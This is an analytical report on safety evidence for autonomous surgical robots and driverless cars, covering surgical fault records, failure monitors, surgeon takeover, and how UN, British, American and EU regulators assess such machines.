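Errors also happen between these actions. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Yasar and Alemzadeh, 2020) lists two from gallbladder operations. An instrument at the wrong angle can tear the liver, and a grasper that squeezes too hard can perforate the gallbladder and lead to an abscess.

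Burns are the easiest hazard to deal with, because the developer can give the robot plain scissors that carry no current. The safety case then only needs evidence that no other instrument in use nearby can burn the patient.

### The outline, with its gaps

| Subclaim | Evidence today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon marked the right tube | Surgeons' record in ordinary operations | Evidence that they check as carefully when a robot makes the cut |
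| The robot clips and cuts the marked tube | SRT-H's eight pig organs | Living tissue that bleeds, unusual anatomy and human patients |
| The clips hold | The record of clips that surgeons placed | Follow-up of patients with clips that a robot placed |
| The instruments stay clear of the main bile duct and don't tear anything | Bench tests of position and force limits | The error in locating soft tissue inside a patient |
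| The robot detects bleeding, a lost view or its own mistakes in time | Monitors tested on bench tasks and in simulation | Tests on real tissue, with proof that the alarm leaves time to act |
| After an alarm, the robot reaches a safe state or the surgeon takes over | Surgeons have finished many operations by other methods after a fault | Takeover times for surgeons who have been watching and not operating |
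| The equipment rarely fails | Millions of operations with surgeon-steered robots | How often a fault that surgeons now handle would injure someone |

There is some evidence for the technological part of this safety case but almost none for the clinical part, because there appear to be no human trials yet.

### What fails in surgeon-steered robots

Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the FDA had collected between 2000 and 2013. The reports covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic procedures in the United States between 2007 and 2013, with about 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000. These were the main kinds of fault:

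| Fault | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | Team switched to non-robotic surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 2% |
| Instruments sparked, or their insulating covers were damaged | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 2% |
| Instruments moved, stopped or switched on or off unexpectedly | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 9% |
| The system reported an error | 536 | 23 | 1 | 62% |
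| The video failed or blurred | 275 | 18 | 0 | 53% |

The last column matters most for an autonomous robot. When the video failed, surgeons usually stopped using the robot and finished the operation another way, which probably helps explain why only 18 of the 275 reports involved an injury. A learned system that kept cutting with a blurred picture could do far more harm. So the developer can use this record as evidence about how often cameras fail, but not about how often a failure would hurt someone when the robot is autonomous.

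The record has serious limits even as evidence about faults. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98 per cent of the reports, and Alemzadeh and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds because many incidents go unreported. Nearly half of the reports don't include the type of surgery, and only 118 are identified as involving gallbladder removal. The cause of an injury is often unclear. In a manual review of reports up to 2012, about 62 per cent of injuries were linked to malfunctions, but in the count for the whole period, only 444 of 1,391 (32 per cent) were. The robots have also changed since 2013.

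The record supports keeping the operational design domain narrow. There were about 52 reported deaths per 100,000 procedures in a group made up mainly of heart, chest, and head and neck surgery, compared with 6 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Some of that difference must come from the patients and the operations, so a good record in easy operations would be poor evidence of safety in difficult ones.

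### Which tube is which

Surgeons removing a gallbladder are taught to cut only after they have cleared the area of fat, separated the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and seen exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. This rule, called the critical view of safety, is closer to a specification than anything for recognising pedestrians. But a camera system would still have to determine what counts as "cleared" and whether a strand of tissue is a structure or a scar.

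The image labels may also be wrong. If a car's detector can't clearly identify a shape at the roadside, someone can usually check it against later footage. In the abdomen, fat or scarring may hide the place where two ducts join, so the surgeon who labels an image can make the same mistake as the network. If surgeons mislabelled one image in 200, a network that matched every label would get a perfect test score and still be wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, which is more than the 0.3 per cent that the top claim allows for all serious injuries. Injecting dye into the ducts and taking an X-ray would give more reliable labels for the test images, but would lengthen each operation.

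### No-go zones and force limits

A no-go zone is a region that the instruments may not enter. Software compares the planned position of the tip with the zone before each movement and blocks any movement that would cross the boundary. Engineers can prove that this comparison is correct. The zone has to surround the real bile duct, though, and the robot has only an estimate of where that is. The margin around the estimate must be at least

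m = e₁ + e₂ + vt

where e₁ is the error in the position of the instrument's tip, e₂ is the error in the estimated position of the duct, v is the speed at which the tissue moves and t is the age of the estimate.

Suppose the tip error is 1 mm, the duct error is 2 mm and tissue moves at 10 mm per second as the patient breathes. If the robot updates its estimate every 0.2 seconds, the margin has to be 5 mm. If blood hides the duct for a full second, the margin grows to 13 mm, and a clip site 10 mm from the main bile duct would then be inside the no-go zone. The robot could wait for a clear view, but the bleeding might get worse in the meantime.

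Even the tip error is hard to determine, because cables drive the instruments of many surgical robots and the tip does not always follow the motors exactly. All these errors are smaller for bone, so the same kind of guard works much better for a knee implant.

Force limits are simpler, because a sensor can measure force without recognising any anatomy. They could reduce the risk that a grasper perforates the gallbladder, but the right limit depends on the patient, because an inflamed wall tears more easily than a healthy one. Force limits also may not prevent the robot from cutting the wrong duct, since that probably takes about as much force as cutting the right one.

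### Monitors for learned robots

Yasar and Alemzadeh built a monitor for surgeon-steered robots that uses only data about the instruments' movements. One network identifies the current movement, such as pushing a needle through tissue, and another trained on that movement checks it for errors. The monitor's F1 score, which reflects both missed errors and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect monitor, was 0.76 on bench suturing and 0.88 on moving blocks with a simulated robot. But the alarms came late, by an average of 0.06 seconds in suturing and 1.7 seconds in the block task. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019), which describes an earlier version, left open how to alert a surgical team safely.

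A newer monitor watches robots that operate by themselves. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a network only on successful demonstrations. From recent images and the robot's commands, it learns what the camera should show a moment later, and it raises an alarm if the real image is too different. To set the threshold, they ran the robot successfully 19 times and took the highest score that occurred. They then tested the monitor on 320 failed runs of four tasks, such as pulling back synthetic tissue and picking up a needle in simulation:

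| | Camera near the instrument | Fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| All failures detected | 95.6% | 46.2% |
| Failures that the researchers induced | 98.7% | 56.5% |
| Failures that the robot made by itself | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| Errors of position or alignment | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| False alarms in successful runs | 2.5% | 0% |

The headline figure of 95.6 per cent is good, but the researchers caused most of the failures it is based on, for example by forcing the gripper open. Even with the better camera, the monitor missed about one in eight of the robot's own failures. It was weakest on position errors, the kind most likely to put a clip in the wrong place.

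The method for setting the threshold gives a statistical guarantee about false alarms. If future successful runs resemble the 19, the monitor should interrupt at most 5 per cent of them. The guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. The monitor would probably miss the worst error, because a robot that smoothly clips and cuts the wrong duct looks much like one that is succeeding. Huang and colleagues designed the monitor to detect faults in execution and leave checks on the procedure to later work.

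The average delay was 0.98 seconds with the camera near the instrument. That may be soon enough if the robot has dropped a needle, but if the scissors take half a second to close, the alarm comes after the cut. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots in general, compares the time of each alarm with the time the robot had left to recover. A surgical safety case should do the same for each hazard, because a detection rate alone does not show how many injuries the monitor would prevent.

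### Stopping safely

A monitor also needs a safe action to switch to. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to stop while carrying a mug, and can put it down only if there is a suitable surface within reach. In surgery, the safe action changes from moment to moment. Before the first clip, the robot can withdraw its instruments. With the duct half cut, finishing the cut may be safer than leaving it. If the artery is bleeding, the robot may need to keep hold of it, and opening its grippers could be the worst thing to do. The developer would have to define a minimal risk condition for each stage of the operation and show that the robot always identifies the stage correctly. In the rabbit experiments, the network meant to recognise the stage did about as well as random guessing.

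### A worked case for an artificial pancreas

The closest published example of a safety case for a machine-learning system that acts on a patient is for an artificial pancreas, a device for people with diabetes that measures blood glucose, predicts how it will change and adjusts the insulin dose. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) argues that the dosing is safe, assuming the predictions are accurate, and argues separately that they are accurate. The same split would suit surgery on the cystic duct, where the assumption would be that the robot has located the right tube.

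Their predictor was a small neural network trained on simulated patients. Its typical error was 3 mg/dL, well inside the limit of 12. Then they used a verifier to check whether it had learned some basic physiology, such as that insulin lowers glucose and food raises it. At first, every property they checked failed. Some held after they narrowed the conditions and adjusted the thresholds. In one of those that still failed, the network could predict that glucose would rise above the starting range in a patient with high glucose who had taken insulin and eaten nothing.

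Some of these failures may be the fault of the thresholds, which Bagheri and colleagues say need medical advice. But the test score was never going to reveal much about dangerous situations, because only 0.25 per cent of the data lay outside the safe range of glucose. Suppose that a predictor was wrong by 50 mg/dL on every one of those samples and perfect on the rest. Its overall error would be

√(0.0025 × 50²) = 2.5 mg/dL

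and it would pass easily. A surgical robot's average score could hide rare anatomy in the same way.

Bagheri and colleagues could write down the property that insulin lowers glucose. An equivalent property for the cystic duct would have to be defined in terms of the pixels of an endoscope image, and verifiers have no specification for that. Bagheri and colleagues also left the argument about deployment undeveloped, including how to monitor the predictor in use, and that argument is a large part of the safety case for a robot that cuts tissue.

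### The surgeon as fallback

Patients expect a surgeon to step in. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants wanted the surgeon physically present even if the robot operated, and some of their concerns were about surgeons relying on the robot too much.

A takeover can work only if the surgeon has enough time. Suppose a surgeon needs one second to notice an alarm, three to understand the picture and two to take control. Six seconds may be quick enough to deal with a small bleeding vessel, but it is too slow to stop scissors that close in half a second. The surgeon can prevent a wrong cut only by having to approve it while the blades are still open. A developer would have to measure takeover times with surgeons who had been watching a robot succeed for an hour, because a volunteer who is expecting an alarm will react faster.

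According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, a surgeon at a console also cannot clearly see the operating table, the patient, the robot or the team, and collisions between the robot's arms, the assistant and the patient are common. In *Robotic Surgery from a Gynaecological Oncology Perspective*, a survey of 152 surgeons and trainees, 32 per cent agreed that robotic surgery had harmed their awareness of the situation compared with ordinary keyhole surgery. They were steering the robot themselves, and someone who only watches an autonomous robot may well be less aware.

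A takeover may need the bedside team too. *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* explains that an assistant has to remove one instrument from a robot arm before inserting another. If the robot is holding scissors when the artery starts to bleed, the surgeon may have to wait for a grasper. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* warns that bedside staff can disengage because the surgeon controls more of the instruments, and an autonomous robot would give them even less to do.

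Skill is harder to measure. If a surgeon removes 100 gallbladders a year and a robot takes over 95 of them, the surgeon has five a year to practise on, probably the most difficult ones. In the survey, surgeons who performed more robotic operations each year were less likely to report a loss of awareness, which is a little indirect evidence that practice matters. A safety case that relies on the surgeon should therefore set a minimum amount of practice, and that number would also need evidence.

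### How the case differs from a car's

| | Driverless car | Surgical robot | What the surgical case needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Usually safe away from traffic | Depends on the stage of the operation | A safe state for every stage |
| Surroundings | Mostly keep their shape | Stretch, tear and bleed when the robot touches them | Tests on living tissue, since recordings can't show the effect of a different action |
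| Correct answer | Later footage usually settles it | May stay hidden even from experts | An independent check, such as an X-ray |
| Harm | Usually visible at once | May appear days later | Follow-up of every patient |
| Trials | Hundreds of millions of miles | Thousands of operations | More evidence from design and laboratory tests |

The last two differences make each other worse. Suppose a group of hospitals uses the robot for 40 operations a week. A test of 1,000 operations would take 25 weeks, plus a month to follow up the last patients. If an update made the clips leak and the leaks took a week to appear, about 40 more people would have the operation before anyone learned of the first leak.

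Surgery also has some advantages over driving. The robot can often wait before an irreversible action, while a car at a crossing has half a second to act. The surgical team can choose suitable patients, who can consent to the risk, unlike pedestrians near an experimental car.

### Designing for certification

One response to all these gaps is to build a different kind of robot. Fiazza and Fiorini, in *Design for Interpretability*, a paper published at the University of Verona in 2021, argue that developers should design surgical robots for certification from the start and keep opaque models out of the finished product. Networks could still help during development. In the operating theatre, they could work only with building blocks that people can interpret. An inspector would then check, among other things, that:

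- the robot has a known default behaviour for every error;
- it has recovery plans for rare but foreseeable events, and can adjust them quickly enough;
- methods based on explicit medical knowledge check whatever the robot concludes from data;
- a log records what the robot decided and what it told the surgeon.

Fiazza and Fiorini also think it unrealistic to expect a surgeon to watch attentively for hours. They would have the robot ask for attention at particular moments, with a specific question. This approach depends on the robot recognising when to ask, but it fits the cystic duct well, since the robot can ask the surgeon to confirm the tube just before the cut.

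Their main argument is that people can properly correct an error only if they can trace it to a decision. If an opaque robot cuts the wrong duct, its developers can retrain it, but they may not know whether they have removed the cause or only this example of it. However, learned systems may handle soft tissue better than anything engineers can write by hand, in which case insisting on transparency would injure more patients. The experiments so far don't settle whether learned systems are better, because the tasks were very different. STAR relied on hand-written planning to stitch the bowel of a live pig, while SRT-H relied on learned movements to clip a duct that somebody had already exposed on a bench.

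A developer could also keep the learned movements but add human-readable rules to restrict the irreversible ones. SRT-H's planning network already chooses from a list of named tasks, so a simple program could block the "cut" task until all three clips are on and the surgeon has confirmed that it is the right tube. Engineers could verify that program in an afternoon, but the program would still need a camera system to detect whether each clip had closed around the whole duct.

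## What do regulators accept as evidence?

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a machine into use while parts of its safety case are still missing. The main authorities in Europe, Britain and the United States ask for different evidence at different times. None sets a maximum crash rate for driverless cars or a maximum injury rate for surgical robots.

### The UN rules for driverless cars

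On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for cars that do all the driving themselves. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted on two identical sets of rules, one under each of two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a maker that gets a car approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement.

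The version under the 1958 Agreement, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), countries that are party to the agreement have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of those countries do.

Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, and UN News (2026) describe what the maker has to provide:

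- a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks over the whole life of the product, which auditors examine;
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the test environments (including the simulators) are credible;
- a safety case for the driving system within its operational design domain;
- monitoring of the cars in use, with reports of incidents and failures.

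Under the draft rules, the car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance metric. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

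Regulators have good reason not to rely on a fixed set of tests, since developers could tune a car to pass it. But approval then depends on how well one authority's staff judge a safety case, and other countries have to accept the decision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also covers those in countries that receive the cars, and Britain's representative answered that it covers only the authority granting the approval.

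Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. In papers for an October meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain pointed out that some requirements have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. It said that little of the model's decision-making is visible, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident would be hard to find. Japan proposed settling these issues before considering amendments. An authority could therefore receive a safety case for a system like SimLingo, which has no separate perception output to measure, before anyone has agreed what such a case must contain.

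Another British paper suggested new requirements for what a car does when it expects help from remote staff and gets none. These would be useful, but they would not address cases where the help is wrong, as it was for the Waymo in Austin that passed a school bus.

The European Commission presented research on safety performance indicators that used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, meaning that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous by this measure than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. But these indicators come from human crashes, and measuring following distance would not have revealed that Cruise's software misclassified a collision.

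### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain plans to use the UN rules for technical approval and then apply its own test. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The transport secretary decides whether it passes, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft of that statement in June 2026 in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026).

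The draft has ten principles, including that cars should obey traffic law, respond to hazards, adapt to the weather, take particular care around vulnerable people and operate only within their limits. The standard throughout is a careful and competent human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent did not. Some of those who did not wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one. The present government rejected a higher standard because nobody has defined one, and because it expects extra demands to delay the cars and their benefits.

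*Automated vehicles* also gives three reasons why there is no numerical target: British trials will be too small to measure crash rates in the short to medium term, benchmarks vary between roads, and crash figures arrive after the decision. Rough arithmetic supports the first reason. British roads have about 0.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so the zero-failure bound would reach that rate only after 600 million miles without a death. A pilot fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 120 years to cover that distance.

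The argument is weaker for injuries. Police record about 80 times as many casualties as deaths, so data from the same fleet could show in about 18 months whether it meets a target for injuries of all kinds. A government could leave such a target out of its decision to authorise the cars and still announce one in advance for the first two years of use.

The government proposes to assess behaviour instead of relying on numbers. Its driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use to assess human drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar idea for automated lane keeping. Its benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

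The weakest step in the British approach is the government's reasoning that if a vehicle behaves like careful and competent drivers, the whole fleet will be as safe as those drivers. A driving test works for people because an examiner can take most of their abilities for granted. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a suit will also stop for one in a high-visibility jacket, but SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images rejected the construction worker far more often than it should have. A short drive with an examiner would probably not have revealed this, so the authority will also need the maker's test data, broken down by the kind of person on the road.

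The Act requires the transport secretary to publish a report each year on how the cars have performed. Under one draft principle, the cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group, which partly addresses Koopman's worry about shifting risk. Unless the government collects crash and mileage data in enough detail to compare groups, the annual report cannot show whether the cars meet that principle.

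### The United States, where makers certify themselves

American regulators do most of their checking after a vehicle is sold. The maker certifies that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect poses an unreasonable risk. The standards mainly cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights and airbags. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals can meet all of them without any federal official assessing how it drives. States can require more, and California used its permit system to take Cruise's cars off the road and Waymo's off the freeways.

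Some federal safety standards assume that a car has a driver, so a car without a steering wheel may need an exemption. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per maker each year if, for instance, the maker shows that they are as safe overall as vehicles that comply, and it can attach conditions. Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, obtained an exemption in July 2026. Oddly, a driverless car that keeps these controls does not face the same federal scrutiny before release.

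NHTSA has finished research on how 81 of its standards could apply to automated vehicles. That work deals with problems in meeting existing standards, such as where a warning light should go when nobody is driving. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the agency also asked in January which standards no longer serve a useful safety purpose. The larger gap is that makers do not yet have a performance standard for automated driving itself to certify against. A project to develop such standards could fill that gap.

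The United States voted for the 1998 version of the UN rules, but this does not make them American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to begin adopting some or all of a regulation, and must notify the forum if it finds it cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. The agency plans to take comments until July 2027.

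The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that a House subcommittee approved in February 2026, would go further and require makers to have a safety case. Its effect would depend on who reviews the safety cases. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, warned NHTSA that safety cases without independent assessment could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It recommended that NHTSA evaluate the cases itself or require outside experts to do so.

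Consumer Reports also wants makers to report the miles their cars drive with the automation on, whether a car had left its operational design domain when it crashed, and whether remote staff were involved. The mileage alone would be enough to calculate a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis, and reporting it would probably cost little.

### How the FDA judges a surgical robot

The FDA checks surgical robots before they go on sale, but it clears most new devices by comparing each with one already on the market. The maker must show that the two have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. Laboratory tests are often enough. Of the 49 surgical robots that Lee and colleagues found, only 19 had clinical test data.

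Comparing a new device with an older one makes sense when the difference is a slightly longer instrument, because the older device's record in patients is still evidence about the new one. But small differences can add up. Suppose the maker's tests could miss a 10 per cent rise in the complication rate from each model to the next. After eight generations, the rate could be more than double the original (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), even though every comparison looked acceptable.

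A robot that decides by itself where to cut would probably not qualify. Surgeons control every movement of most robots already on sale, so whether software can identify the right duct is a new safety question. The FDA has a separate route, called De Novo, for novel devices of low or moderate risk. The maker must show that general rules and special requirements for that type of device can control the risks. Devices with the highest risk need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which usually involves clinical trials.

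Once a device is authorised through the De Novo route, later makers can use it as the comparison for their own. The evidence for the first autonomous clip-and-cut robot could therefore determine what its competitors have to show. If that evidence were a trial of 300 patients with no serious injuries, the zero-failure bound would be 1 per cent, over three times the rate in the previous section's top claim. A second maker could then enter the market by showing that its robot resembled the first.

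The FDA also lets makers get some software changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the maker will test them, and what risks they could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. A plan for a robot that clips the cystic duct might allow engineers to retrain the network that checks the clips, provided the new version still detects at least 99 per cent of badly closed clips in a fixed test.

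The plan's main strength is that the maker commits to a test before knowing the result. This helps only if the maker chooses the right test. The most dangerous version of Yee and colleagues' software, for example, would have passed a test based on prediction error.

### European device law and the AI Act

In the European Union, private or public organisations called notified bodies check medical devices above the lowest risk class. National authorities appoint them, and the maker pays for the assessment. The maker has to reduce risks as far as possible, use clinical evidence to show that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks, and keep collecting data once the device is on sale. It can use evidence from a similar device, but has to show that the two are equivalent technically, biologically and clinically.

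The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. Makers will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028.

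One oversight requirement is hard to apply to surgery. Where appropriate, the person in charge must be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. To meet this requirement, the developer first has to work out what state is safe for a robot that is holding a bleeding artery.

No authority appears to have set out what a fully autonomous surgical robot must show. Part of the difficulty is legal. Yang, Cambias and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a highly autonomous robot would be practising medicine as well as being a medical device, and the FDA regulates devices but not medical practice. Surgeons qualify through years of supervised training and examinations, while regulators approve devices on the basis of tests and documents. Regulators have not said whether a robot surgeon would need one kind of evidence, and if so which, or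 both.

Aviation regulators are in a similar position, since European guidance on machine-learning components first covered systems that assist people and left more autonomous ones for later.

### What takes the place of a demonstration

None of these regimes waits for a measured rate of serious harm, so they all rely on substitutes. The most prominent substitute in the UN rules is an audit of the maker's processes. Such audits can take place before release and stay relevant when the software changes, which suits cars that receive frequent updates. At the October meetings the Netherlands proposed an additional management system for AI, partly so that makers would not need a new approval whenever they update a model. But Waymo, whose safety case programme passed an outside audit, introduced its school-bus fault in an ordinary update. An authority that no longer approves each update would need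 another way to notice a fault like that, such as a fixed set of tests that every new version must undergo.

The FDA's main substitute is comparison with a familiar device, and the careful and competent driver serves as a similar benchmark for cars. An inspector can measure two surgical instruments side by side, but the driver is imaginary, so the carmaker has to build a model of one, such as Waymo's simulated attentive human. A regulator that accepts such a benchmark should examine the model as closely as the car.

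The safety of robotic surgery depends heavily on human supervision. A hospital can use a robot whose reliability nobody has established, as long as the surgeon can notice an error and correct it in time. Regulators could now demand evidence that surgeons can do this, before anyone applies to sell a fully autonomous robot.

The remaining substitutes, staged release and recall, limit how many people an unsafe machine can hurt. Recall is unusually quick for cars because a company can fix thousands of them in days with a software update. But a recall starts only after someone notices the fault, and it can't help a patient whose bile duct a surgical robot has already cut.

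### Should the public carry the risk?

The main argument for allowing use before safety has been fully demonstrated is that it cannot be fully demonstrated any other way. Driving hundreds of millions of miles requires a fleet on public roads, and bench tests on pig organs cannot show how patients recover. The other argument is that, if the machines are safer, delaying them leads to deaths they would have prevented.

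It is easy to underestimate how many lives a delay could lose. Suppose a country has 1,600 road deaths a year, and driverless cars cause half as many deaths per mile as human drivers. Over four years, their share of all driving would grow from 0.1 per cent to 1, 5 and finally 20 per cent. They would save about one life in the first year. But postponing the whole process by a year would lower their share in those four years by 0.1, 0.9, 4 and 15 percentage points respectively. These reductions add up to 20 points, equivalent to losing a full year's benefit at the 20 per cent share, or 160 lives.

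If the cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers and did 0.1 per cent of the driving, they would cause about 3.2 deaths in the first year, compared with 1.6 if humans did the same driving. On these numbers, a small early release risks one or two extra deaths for a chance to save 160 lives, which looks like an easy decision.

A staged release limits harm only if somebody would notice that the cars were dangerous. A fleet that causes an average of 3.2 deaths a year still has a 38 per cent chance of causing no more than two in a given year, which would look normal. If the regulator took this as reassurance and let the fleet grow to 20 per cent of all driving, the cars would cause 320 extra deaths a year. A staged release therefore depends on the injury counts and indicators used to decide whether the next stage goes ahead, and somebody has to set the thresholds before the results come in.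 None of the car regimes described here sets thresholds in advance, and Waymo keeps its own targets private.

Better monitoring also does not answer the objection that the people who face the early risk are often not the ones who benefit. A pedestrian has no say in whether a company tests its predictions on her street. In a Consumer Reports survey, 68 per cent of American adults thought that safety standards should be stricter for driverless cars than for ordinary ones. A patient can at least refuse to join a trial of a surgical robot, but her consent means little if the surgeon cannot tell her how often the robot fails.

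Supporters of early release can answer that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers either. This is a fair point about cars that already have a good injury record in similar conditions. But applying it to a company that has published neither its mileage nor its safety case means assuming that its cars are safe, which the company has yet to show.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the maker must show | Who checks before release | After release |
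|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules for cars, 1958 treaty (not yet in force) | Safety management system, credible tests, safety case | The approval authority of one country; the others accept its decision | The maker monitors the cars and reports incidents |
| Great Britain (principles still in draft) | Technical approval, then careful and competent driving | The approval authority, then the transport secretary | Yearly public report; investigations and sanctions |
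| United States, cars | That the vehicle meets equipment and crash standards | The maker itself; NHTSA if the car needs an exemption; some states | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| FDA, similar device | Same use and comparable safety to a device on sale | FDA | Reports of harm and malfunctions; recalls; changes agreed in advance |
| FDA, novel device | That special requirements control the risks; for the highest risks, usually clinical trials | FDA | The same, plus any follow-up studies that the FDA orders |
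| EU, medical devices | That benefits outweigh remaining risks; AI Act duties from August 2028 | A notified body | Continued data collection; national authorities can restrict or withdraw the device |
| Fully autonomous surgical robot | Apparently not set out anywhere | The same bodies as for other devices | The same duties as for other devices |
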